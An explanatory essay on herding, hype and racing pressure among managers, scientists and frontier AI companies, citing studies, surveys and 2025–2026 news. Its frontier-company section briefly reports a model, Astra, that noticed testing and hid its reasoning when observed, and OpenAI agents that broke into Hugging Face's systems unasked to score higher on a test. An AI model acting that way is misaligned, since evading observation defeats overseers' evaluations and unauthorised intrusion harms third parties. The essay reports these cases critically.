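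Suppose an investment earns $1 million if it succeeds and loses $2 million if it fails, and everyone initially gives it a 60 percent chance of success. Each manager's private analysis is right 70 percent of the time. Dana's analysis is favourable, so she invests. Eli's is unfavourable. The two analyses cancel out, which leaves Eli with the original 60 percent. His company should decline, because investing would lose $200,000 on average. But if employers simply give credit for being right, Eli does better to invest, because success is still more likely than failure.

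Scharfstein and Stein thought that this kind of herding required good managers to make similar mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that this is necessary only in a special case. In this example, Eli has a reason to copy Dana even though their analyses are independent. The reason would be stronger if good managers made similar mistakes, because disagreeing with a colleague would then suggest that at least one of the two has poor judgement.

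Eli sincerely expects the investment to succeed, so asking him whether he does would not expose the problem. A better test is whether he would still invest if his pay depended on the profit, or if nobody outside the company could see his choice. The same test works for an executive who approves an AI project that every competitor already has.

### Imitation and management fashion

In the models so far, people know what success would look like, but with a new technology they often don't. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (1983) explain why organisations in the same field become so similar by describing three pressures: coercion by governments and others an organisation depends on, shared professional norms, and imitation. Imitation is more likely when goals are vague or people don't understand the technology well. These pressures make organisations more alike,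 but not necessarily more efficient.

There is plenty of uncertainty about AI. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) points out that experts and companies disagree about what makes a model "smart", and claims that nobody can confidently say which of two models is smarter. That claim is too strong, since developers regularly give different models the same tests. But a hospital may not know which of these tests predicts whether a model will help its nurses. It can much more easily find out what a famous hospital has bought. If organisations are adopting AI by imitation, they will copy the most prestigious adopters even when others with problems closer to their own have had better results.

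*Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) describes how consultants, management gurus, the business press and business schools spread management fashions, which are fairly short-lived collective beliefs that a technique is at the forefront of management progress. These fashion setters race each other to promote the next technique, because those who are late look irrelevant. Managers want to appear both rational and up to date, so a familiar technique loses its appeal even if it works. A consultant can therefore face competitive pressure to announce an AI race, whether or not the clients are in one.

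Abrahamson's main example is the quality circle, a regular meeting at which workers discuss how to improve quality. By one estimate, 90 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, adopted quality circles in the early 1980s. A later survey found that more than 80 percent of the Fortune 500 companies that adopted them in the 1980s had dropped them by 1987. The number of articles about them peaked in 1983 and returned to its old level by 1986.

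A technique's rise and fall doesn't prove that it was a fashion. Abrahamson acknowledges that companies might adopt a technique to solve a real problem and drop it once the problem has gone. He also thinks that technical and economic changes influence what managers adopt, alongside the wish to look modern. In a later study, also called *Management Fashion*, Abrahamson and Fairchild found that writing was emotional, enthusiastic and poorly reasoned while a fashion was rising, and more careful once it was in decline. Excited writing about AI is therefore some evidence of fashion, but people can also get excited about something that works.

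### Private doubts that nobody mentions

A group can even act on a belief that most of its members doubt, if they mistakenly think the others hold it. Psychologists call this mistake pluralistic ignorance. *Pluralistic ignorance*, a history of the idea's use in research on organisations, traces it to the social psychologist Floyd Allport in the 1920s.

Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, studied how pluralistic ignorance might keep a bad strategy going. They surveyed outside directors, who sit on a company's board but don't work for it, at more than 200 medium-sized public corporations. When a company is doing badly, an outside director may worry about its strategy but underestimate how many colleagues share the worry. The director keeps quiet, and the others take this silence as support. The Stanford Social Innovation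 Review's summary of the study adds that nonprofit boards may persist with poor strategies for the same reason.

Neither account is about AI, but a board could approve an AI budget in the same way, with few of its members believing in it. Unlike the other mechanisms, this one is simple to test. An anonymous poll can ask each director whether the company needs to hurry and how many of the other directors think so. If most say no to the first question but expect the others to say yes, the board has a problem of communication rather than evidence. If most say yes to the first question, they may still be wrong, but not because they misjudged what the other directors think.

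### The DeepSeek shock

In January 2025, a Chinese AI model suddenly changed the minds of investors and politicians. On January 20, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. On DeepSeek's own tests, it roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in mathematics and programming. A week later, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17 percent in a day, erasing almost $600 billion of its market value. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment".

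Investors and politicians drew different conclusions. Nvidia's fall makes sense if investors concluded that good AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. Politicians concluded that China was catching up and the United States had to move faster. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for controls on chip exports to China and warned that if the Chinese government could match American AI, it would abuse human rights and act aggressively abroad with far less restraint.

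The reaction to R1 was partly based on new evidence. People could run the model themselves, and it showed that a Chinese company could build a strong reasoning model within months of o1. But one of the most influential figures was older and covered less than many people realised. In December 2024, DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3, the model on which it built R1, at about $5.6 million, and had clearly said that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Commentators often repeated the figure as if it were the whole cost of catching up with OpenAI.

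The timing also suggests that people were reacting to each other. The cost figure had been public for a month, and R1 for a week, before Nvidia's shares fell sharply. By then, DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart, and the story had reached people who don't read technical reports. The fall then became part of the story. This fits a cascade, but we can't rule out from the share price alone that investors needed a week to understand what R1 meant.

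Later events supported only part of the initial reaction. Nvidia's shares recovered within months, and the company was worth $4 trillion by July, so investors had evidently stopped expecting DeepSeek to destroy demand for its chips. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models trailed leading American ones, especially in software engineering and cybersecurity, and that one American model did similar work to DeepSeek's best for about a third less money. The centre belongs to a government that wants to beat China, and it compared DeepSeek with some American models released after R1. Its results therefore don't show that R1 was far behind o1 in January, but they are evidence against DeepSeek having a lasting cost advantage.

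### "Deep hype" and promises with no deadline

Investors could check their first impression of R1 against later tests and sales, but claims about AGI are harder to check. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that this is why the excitement lasts. Ordinary hype usually surrounds a particular product and fades when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so the promise never clearly fails.

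Belsunces Gonçalves divides the uncertainties that sustain belief in a race into two groups. Four concern AGI itself: what the term means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics. Each leaves room for stories that make AGI feel close and important. In geopolitics, for example, comparisons with nuclear weapons and talk of an "AGI arms race" present AI developers as strategic assets and help justify projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure.

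Venture capital, which funds young companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously, gives people a reason to keep telling these stories. Investors can profit from a technology long before anyone knows whether it will work, and Belsunces Gonçalves says they encourage founders to overpromise. Their money then makes the promises look more believable. Warnings that AGI could end humanity also help these stories spread, because they suggest that AGI is coming and that its builders are very important.

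This is a plausible account of how a belief could survive without good evidence, but the paper doesn't show that it explains the belief in AGI. The paper relies on selected statements by well-known people and doesn't measure whether those statements changed what investors thought. It also treats AGI as technically infeasible, which was already controversial in 2025 and is harder to defend now. If AGI is feasible, some of those statements could be reasonable forecasts.

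The paper's examples fit poorly with its claim that AGI is always receding. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028. In 2025 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expected it to begin in 2030. The date slipped only two years in fourteen, and the two men may not have meant quite the same thing by AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves's argument about definitions is stronger. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed to define achieving AGI partly as making at least $100 billion in profits, which is a very different test from matching human abilities. People can keep the same date by changing the test, so a useful check on any forecast is whether the forecaster said in advance what would prove it wrong.

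### When copying is sensible

Copying others can still be sensible. Even with the risk of a wrong cascade, a baker late in the queue is right 75.3 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if she relies on her own trial. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that people learn from others because others often know something useful. A manager who ignores what competitors do loses that information.

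How much a baker can learn from other bakers' purchases depends on how much those bakers know. If each baker's trial of the machine were only 55 percent accurate, joining a cascade would raise her chance of being right to just 56.6 percent, however many bakers had already bought it. This is especially a problem with new technologies, because many people can adopt them before anyone has good evidence. Other people's choices are better evidence if they were made independently. If ten banks bought an AI system on the same consultant's advice, their purchases provide roughly one piece of evidence.

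Seeing other buyers' results as well as their purchases also helps. If bakers could see how each other's trials turned out, later ones would eventually almost always choose correctly. The other buyers must also have similar needs. A dough machine that pays for itself in a large bakery may be useless in a small one, and an AI tool that saves a software company money may do nothing for a hospital.

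Sometimes copying others makes sense even when their choices are no evidence of the quality of what they chose. If a rival bakery uses a new machine to cut its prices, a baker may lose customers unless she buys one too. She is then responding to competitive pressure, and should look at her sales rather than at how many other bakers have bought the machine.

Choices that are sensible for each person can still leave the group badly informed. When Ben's trial contradicts Anna's choice, he is as likely to be right if he follows his own trial as if he tosses a coin. If every baker in that position followed their own trial, cascades would be right 84.5 percent of the time instead of 75.3 percent.

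## Researchers: the fear of being scooped or made irrelevant

Scientists often can't see what their rivals are doing, because a team may keep quiet until its paper comes out. If that paper contains the result another team was about to publish, the first team has "scooped" the second. Scientists have long worried about this. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) cites a 1974 survey in which nearly two-thirds of scientists said they had been scooped at least once, and a third were moderately to very concerned about being scooped on their current work.

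It is usually hard to check whether such worries are justified, because teams that are scooped often abandon their projects and leave no record. The economists Hill and Stein found an exception in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

### What second place costs

Journals require structural biologists to upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish. The archive records the upload date but keeps the data hidden until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If two teams upload the same structure before either team's data is public, they must have worked on it independently.

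In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these dates to identify 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects. The team whose structure became public first won. The losing team had already finished and would have been first if the other team hadn't existed, so comparing the two papers shows the effect of coming second. Winners might be better scientists, but the outcomes were hard to predict from the teams' records, and Hill and Stein adjusted for the differences they could observe.

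The losing paper was only 2.6 percent less likely to be published, but nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals. It also received 21 percent fewer citations, so the winner got about 56 percent of the pair's total. Whoever publishes first therefore gets only a small majority of the credit, whereas in Loury's patent race the winner gets all of the reward.

A team's reputation can matter more than whether it finishes first. A well-known laboratory that beat a lesser-known one got 65 percent of their combined citations, while a lesser-known laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46 percent.

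Scientists who lost a race received 20 percent fewer citations for their later work than those who won. The gap was larger for novices (34 percent) than for veterans (16 percent). Five years after the race, the losers were also about 6 percent less likely to still be contributing structures to the archive.

These figures cover only teams that had finished before a rival published. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their data but not yet uploaded a structure. Those that carried on took 1.4 years longer than the teams in the main sample. They added more structures, wrote more about what the protein does, and often used the winner's structure to help solve their own. Their citation gap was 28 percent. The 28 percent figure leaves out teams that gave up after seeing the rival's paper, so the full effect of losing early is probably larger.

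### Scientists expect much worse

Hill and Stein then asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project, and to estimate the chance that someone would scoop them before publication. They also asked how many citations the scientists' own paper would get if a competitor scooped them with a paper in *Science* that received 100. 822 scientists took part, though not everyone answered every question.

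| | Scientists' average estimate | Measured in the archive | Measured in the most similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the race before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 13.5% |

The last column covers races in which the losing team learned early that it had lost and at least one team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, because these races best match the imagined situation.

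The two exaggerations multiply. A scientist with average beliefs would expect a finished project to lose about 16 percent of its citations because of the threat of a rival (27 percent of 59 percent). In the most similar cases, the expected loss is about 1 percent. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill says in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025).

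Some of the gap may come from how people understood the question. Hill and Stein counted only rivals who had solved a nearly identical molecule, while a scientist might also worry about a paper that overlaps in some other way. The survey also asked about a single paper, and a doctoral student who fears for her future has more reason to worry than one paper's citation figures suggest. Even so, these points are very unlikely to explain the whole difference between 1 percent and 16 percent.

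This is a rare case where the three questions from the start can be answered separately. Some structural biologists really are racing, many more believe they might be, and losing does some harm, but much less than they fear.

### How competition affects the work

Fear of a rival could still be useful if it made people work harder. To measure its effect on quality, Hill and Stein needed to know which proteins scientists would have considered important before starting. They used information available at that point, such as the type of protein, its organism and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations a structure would receive. They call this prediction the structure's potential.

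They measured quality separately, using technical scores in the archive that a scientist can't improve by writing a more exciting paper. One is resolution, the finest detail the experimental data can show. Others measure how well the proposed structure fits those data and how many of its parts have unlikely shapes.

Hill and Stein compared protein structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were 60 percent more likely to be in a race. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, but the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

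Another possible explanation is that important proteins are harder to solve. Hill and Stein tested this with structural genomics groups, government-funded researchers whose job is to solve a wide variety of proteins. These researchers have less at stake in coming first. Only 19 percent of their structures lead to a journal article, compared with 83 percent for everyone else.

Quality also falls with potential in the genomics groups, but less steeply than elsewhere, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain the whole pattern. The two kinds of researcher do work of similar quality on the least promising proteins, and a gap opens as potential rises. The decline is about 0.4 standard deviations smaller in the genomics groups, a difference that Hill and Stein attribute to competition. The same comparison suggests that competition shortens work on the most promising proteins by over four months.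 The genomics groups, if anything, spend slightly longer on them.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the genomics groups tend to choose simpler proteins, but adjusting for size and complexity barely changes the result. The comparison may also understate the effect of competition. If the genomics researchers care about priority a little, competition harms their work too, and the subtraction removes part of the effect.

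Other scientists later close about three-quarters of the quality gap by producing better versions of the same structures, but the first improvement takes 3.1 years on average and usually requires a new experiment with a new crystal. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The lower figure is based on about 19,000 repeats at $80,000 each, and the higher one on about 55,000 at $160,000. The higher count includes repeats that didn't improve quality, so it probably overstates the cost of hurrying. Neither figure subtracts the benefit of having a rough structure sooner, which may be enough to learn what a protein does. Designing a drug takes more precision, and about 35 percent of the structures from outside the genomics groups miss a proposed threshold for resolution.

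An experiment by the same economists comes close to isolating the effect of believing that a rival exists. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with some preliminary results. Half read that another team was almost certainly working on something very similar, and half read that almost certainly nobody was. Those who read about a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks, with the largest reductions (5 to 10 percent) in repeating key experiments and running additional ones.

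The answers concern an imaginary project, and people may not like to admit they would skip a check. But the only difference between the groups was what they believed about a rival. If scientists overestimate how often rivals exist, some are probably rushing for no reason. Hill and Stein didn't measure how much of the low-quality work comes from this mistake.

### How far the result carries over to AI

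Hill and Stein give three conditions under which another field would show the same pattern. Researchers must broadly agree in advance on which projects are promising, or they won't crowd into the same ones. Losing must carry some penalty. And quality must depend on steady work rather than on a sudden insight that extra time doesn't help produce.

They repeated their experiment in other sciences, including ecology, immunology, optics and social psychology, and received 8,237 complete responses. In every field, people planned to finish sooner when they believed they had a rival, and in almost every field they planned fewer checks. Fewer than one in ten of the researchers they contacted completed the survey, and none of the fields was computing or mathematics. Still, results this consistent make it likely that AI researchers also hurry when they think a rival is close.

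The 21 percent penalty is much less likely to carry over to AI research. A protein has one correct structure, so the second paper adds less than it might in a field with more open questions. On the other hand, a second experiment helps to confirm the first, while a second proof of the same theorem may attract less interest. Publishing habits also differ. In a survey of structural biologists, 80 percent said they rarely or never share a paper before a journal publishes it, whereas many AI researchers post theirs online before peer review.

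Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Else Does It*, interviewed 15 people about this habit, most of them doctoral students or professors working on AI or on how people use computers. Thirteen talked about how fast the field produces research, and several of them said they feared being scooped. One had seen two very similar papers appear two days apart and thought that either team would have lost its claim to novelty by waiting. A preprint puts a public date on the work within days, but another participant explained that a conference might take a year or more to accept a paper, by which time other researchers would usually have had the same idea.

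This protects a team that has finished, but it could make the earlier stages more rushed, because teams now race to post the first preprint. The doctoral student who worried about the year-long wait said that researchers used to spend a year on a good problem, but now look for "low-hanging fruit" and either do it fast or give it up. He also said he had to fight the fear of missing out, which he blamed on social media.

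Researchers had other reasons to post preprints. Thirteen wanted more people to notice their work, and eleven complained about poor or overly strict reviews. Nine described preprinting as a norm in their community, and one professor started doing it because her collaborators in computer science did. Following colleagues in this way is closer to the imitation described in the previous section than to a race. With 15 interviews, Zhou and colleagues can show that these motives exist and how people explain them, but not how common each one is.

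The number of papers has grown fast enough to make such worries understandable. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, calculate that output per person in AI more than doubled in a decade, to over 4.5 papers a year, more than twice the rate in the other areas of computer science they examined. They say that work is now commonly outdated by the time its authors present it, and that a paper rejected once often isn't new enough for the next conference.

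"Per person" here means per university faculty member, with anyone who works in several areas counted as a fraction of a person in each. Professors publish with their students, so the figure doesn't mean that a typical AI researcher writes a paper every 12 weeks. It also doesn't measure fear, since larger research groups, better software and more generous credit for co-authors could all raise it. Chen and colleagues support their account of a community under strain with 405 Reddit discussion threads, more than 71 percent of them negative, but people who are happy with a conference have less reason to start a thread about it.

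### Pressure to work on AI

Researchers in neighbouring fields fear that nobody will care about their subject unless it involves AI. They worry less about being scooped.

Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues' *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026) reports a survey of 457 researchers who study how people build software, most of whom responded in the summer of 2025. Fifty-eight percent felt pressure to link their research to generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) or to collaborate with AI researchers, and fifty-five percent felt pressure to use generative AI and learn about it.

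The first question was about pressure to do this "in order to stay relevant, progress in your field, or secure funding", so a yes could mean several things. Someone whose funder prefers AI projects faces competitive pressure, because they could lose a grant by leaving AI out, even if it adds nothing to the research. Someone who has merely noticed that colleagues are all writing about AI may just fear missing out. One respondent described competitive pressure, writing that in a proposal "you MUST mention something about GenAI; otherwise, you're irrelevant". Testing this would require comparing the success rates of similar proposals with and without AI, which a survey of opinions can't do.

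Researchers may also move towards AI simply because they think it is changing their field. Of the respondents who used generative AI for research, 58 percent thought it had already had a large impact on their field, and 85 percent expected one within five years. If they are right, moving towards AI is a sensible response to a change in how people write software. The pressure may still push too many people in the same direction. One respondent complained that software engineering had become "a second-class AI community".

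Trinkenreich and colleagues invited authors from six leading conferences and journals, so the respondents were active researchers, but people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. The paper's main results are for the 339 respondents who already used generative AI in their research, so the two percentages may not apply to those who didn't.

### Mathematicians and AI-assisted scooping

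Young mathematicians may have both worries, since a rival using AI may solve their problem first and AI may also make their skills less valuable. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports answers from 268 people, collected between September 17 and October 8, 2026. About 85 percent were graduate students, and the rest had temporary research posts.

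Some researchers described cases that had already happened. One had lost a moderate result to a group using AI. Another had presented unfinished work to a visiting student, who then sent the head of the laboratory an AI-generated proof for one of the problems. The laboratory had chosen to work on the problem with little help from AI, and the student hadn't mentioned any plan to use AI on it. A third said new AI results had made collaborators' papers unpublishable.

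Respondents also said the threat changes how they work. Some no longer like to discuss unfinished work. One said authors can no longer safely list open problems at the end of a paper, and another said partial results are now too risky to publish because someone may quickly solve the whole problem. A third said the thought of spending two months on a well-known conjecture, only for AI to solve it on the first attempt, had discouraged them from at least two projects.

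Structural biologists greatly overestimate the danger from rivals, but it doesn't follow that mathematicians do too. The 3 percent figure comes from 19 years of races between laboratories that needed crystals, equipment and many months. A rival with a good AI model may need only the statement of the problem, and the models are improving so quickly that last year's rate of scooping would be a poor guide to next year's. On October 6, after almost all the respondents had answered, OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so the respondents may well have underestimated the danger.

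Hurrying may do a different kind of damage in mathematics. A computer can check that a proof is correct, so speed needn't mean more errors, but it can produce proofs that nobody understands. One respondent had been stuck for several weeks because their project depended on an AI-generated paper that none of its human authors could explain clearly. As with a poor protein structure, the people who publish first leave part of the work to others.

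Another respondent would prefer never to use AI in mathematics but felt "a competitive pressure" to use it, and would gladly follow a rule limiting its use if the whole field adopted one. They are like a team in the earlier example that would wait if it could trust its rival to. Others were much happier with AI. Some said it had made them faster, and one was relaxed about it solving problems: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

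Of the 266 people who answered the question, 69.9 percent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. That figure doesn't isolate the fear of being scooped, because people also worried about funding, jobs and whether the work would still be enjoyable. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. They spread it through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to respond, and the percentage shouldn't be applied to all young mathematicians. The written answers are more useful as evidence of how the pressure works, since even a few cases show that AI-assisted scooping happens.

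One respondent suggested that mathematicians should ask around more often before starting on a problem, to avoid competing for it. Structural biologists once had a stronger custom. If a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left that team to work out the structure. According to Hill and Stein, the custom became too hard to enforce as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer. Some journals now try to limit the harm of being scooped instead. *Race to the bottom*, a 2021 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, gives the example of *eLife*, whose editors won't penalise a paper because a similar one came out a few weeks or months earlier.

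## Frontier companies: what competition makes them do

A frontier company that finishes second may have spent billions of dollars on a model that customers pass over for a better one, whereas a structural biologist who finishes second still gets a paper. Leads are also short. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

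Executives have reasons to exaggerate competitive pressure, since it excuses rushing and makes their products sound important. Their actions are better evidence, especially when acting requires them to give something up.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk until it had the required protections. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that this promise might have required the company to pause development while competitors carried on. In February 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its policy without that unilateral commitment.

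OpenAI already had a similar exception. Since 2025, its Preparedness Framework, which describes how the company handles dangerous capabilities, has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change adds little to the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, treats this as permission to cut corners whenever someone else does. That is a little harsh given the conditions, the last of which lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards, but not to the level of a careless competitor's.

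Neither change proves that a company became less careful in practice, but both suggest that its leaders expected to have to choose between following their own rules and keeping up with rivals, and didn't want to commit themselves in advance. If they expected a rival to build the same dangerous system anyway, they may have been thinking about safety as well as sales, but they were still letting their rivals' behaviour determine their own.

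Testing has become faster too. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups days to test new models for serious risks, down from months. OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient, automated tests, so less time doesn't necessarily mean worse testing.

According to Rodriguez, safety testers found in 2026 that OpenAI's new model, Astra, detected about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't judge whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez blames competition, arguing that every week of waiting gives rivals a chance to win over customers, investors and researchers. This motive is plausible, though a company without rivals might also be impatient to sell its product.

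### Paying to stay in front

The companies also spend heavily to avoid falling behind. Alphabet, which owns Google, spent about $52 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024, and in February 2026 it told investors to expect between $175 billion and $185 billion in 2026. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July 2024 that investing too little was a much greater risk than investing too much, because Google could find other uses for data centres it had built too early. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a similar argument in September 2025, saying that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that investing too little was the greater risk.

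This reasoning can justify building data centres that the company will probably not need. Suppose that idle data centres would cost it $10 billion, while having too few would cost it $50 billion in lost business. It should then build them if it thinks the chance of needing them is more than one in six. So heavy spending shows that executives think running short would be very expensive, not that they are sure of the demand, and outsiders can't easily check that estimate of the expense. Google's history is some evidence against the worst fears. ChatGPT caught it unprepared in 2022, and it has since returned to the front, although few companies could have afforded the recovery.

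In the prospectus for its November 2026 share sale, Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model Claude helps to build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. It presented this recursive self-improvement as a potential competitive advantage. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharply critical commentary, quotes Anthropic's warning in the same document that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. A prospectus is better evidence than a speech, because a company can get into legal trouble for false statements in it.

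### Slowing down anyway

If this pressure were irresistible, no company would ever slow down alone. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic did so more than once.

In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher in a cybersecurity test. Nobody had asked them to attack it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause model training. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

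Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public between February and June. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's later estimate that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. The delay did not ruin the company, which raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record. But delaying a release is easier than delaying research, because the company can keep working on its next model.

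By early September Anthropic had also temporarily changed its pace of development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, called this a good first step in an interview with Fortune (2026). But he wanted all the leading companies to slow down predictably and in ways outsiders could verify, and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

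Ten days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to adopt pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, behaving just as badly, could cause a catastrophe.

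Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody knew how to use the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn little from them about preventing such behaviour. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

### What a six-week delay costs

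On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

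Anthropic continued smaller-scale research while it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving over 100 more. The company will extend the delay if the improvements aren't good enough by January.

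Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading companies are so close together. It would be half the lead of a company three months ahead. But a computer model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Eli Lifland, who works there, reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) and thinks it is slightly too low.

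A likely reason for the difference is that research continues while the large training run waits. Staff can test ideas on small models, and the run that begins in January can use what they learn. A six-week delay can still matter commercially, because customers get the new model later, but it matters much less for how soon AI becomes dangerous.

The six-week delay shows that Anthropic's leaders expected the company to survive it, which is evidence against the claim that competition leaves a frontier company no choice at all. It doesn't show what harm a much bigger slowdown would do to the company. If Lifland's estimate is right, Anthropic gives up very little research, so the delay does the company little harm but also does little for safety. Stopping all research on more capable models for six weeks would be a much harder test, and neither company has announced doing that.

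A voluntary delay also does not show how much other companies would lose by slowing down. The companies that volunteer are likely to be those with the least to lose, and they may get something in return, such as better security or goodwill in Congress. A company in fourth place, with less money and no reputation for safety, could lose much more by waiting.

Even a complete six-week stop would offset only part of the recent acceleration in AI development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a company that stopped for six weeks would make about as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92.

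WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches gives good reasons not to read the rise as investors' response to the delay. The stock was joining MSCI's global indexes at the end of that day, which forced many funds to buy it. The delay was also already public, since the prospectus had disclosed in October that Anthropic was putting off pretraining a new model "for more than a month".

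Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for their later stages of training. Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the delay, because a false prospectus carries legal risk, but a real delay could still have come at a convenient time.

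Another of Anthropic's measures could slow AI development more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment and wants a law that would make all frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if it stayed in place while AI took over more of that research. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months. During the wait, a company can't use its best tool for getting ahead, so this measure is a better test of how much competitive disadvantage the company will accept. So far, Anthropic has agreed on its own only to the 14-day wait.

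### Asking for a rule that binds everyone

In a July letter that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of the frontier companies wrote that every company and country faced "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

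Axios compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. In the strict version of that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. An agreement between companies in that position would need enforcement, because each would gain by breaking it. The two teams in the earlier payoff table would need only a promise that both believed.

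Statements by the companies' leaders fit the easier case better. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Altman responded to Amodei's September essay with "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". In their November 30 proposal, Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. If that is the main obstacle, letting independent inspectors into each company could solve much of the problem. But a company that planned to break an agreement would also say it only wanted reassurance, so we can't tell from these statements which game the companies are playing.

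Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods improve. To pass each one, a company would have to show it has adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor its models. They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and have published OpenAI's figures though these are commercially sensitive.

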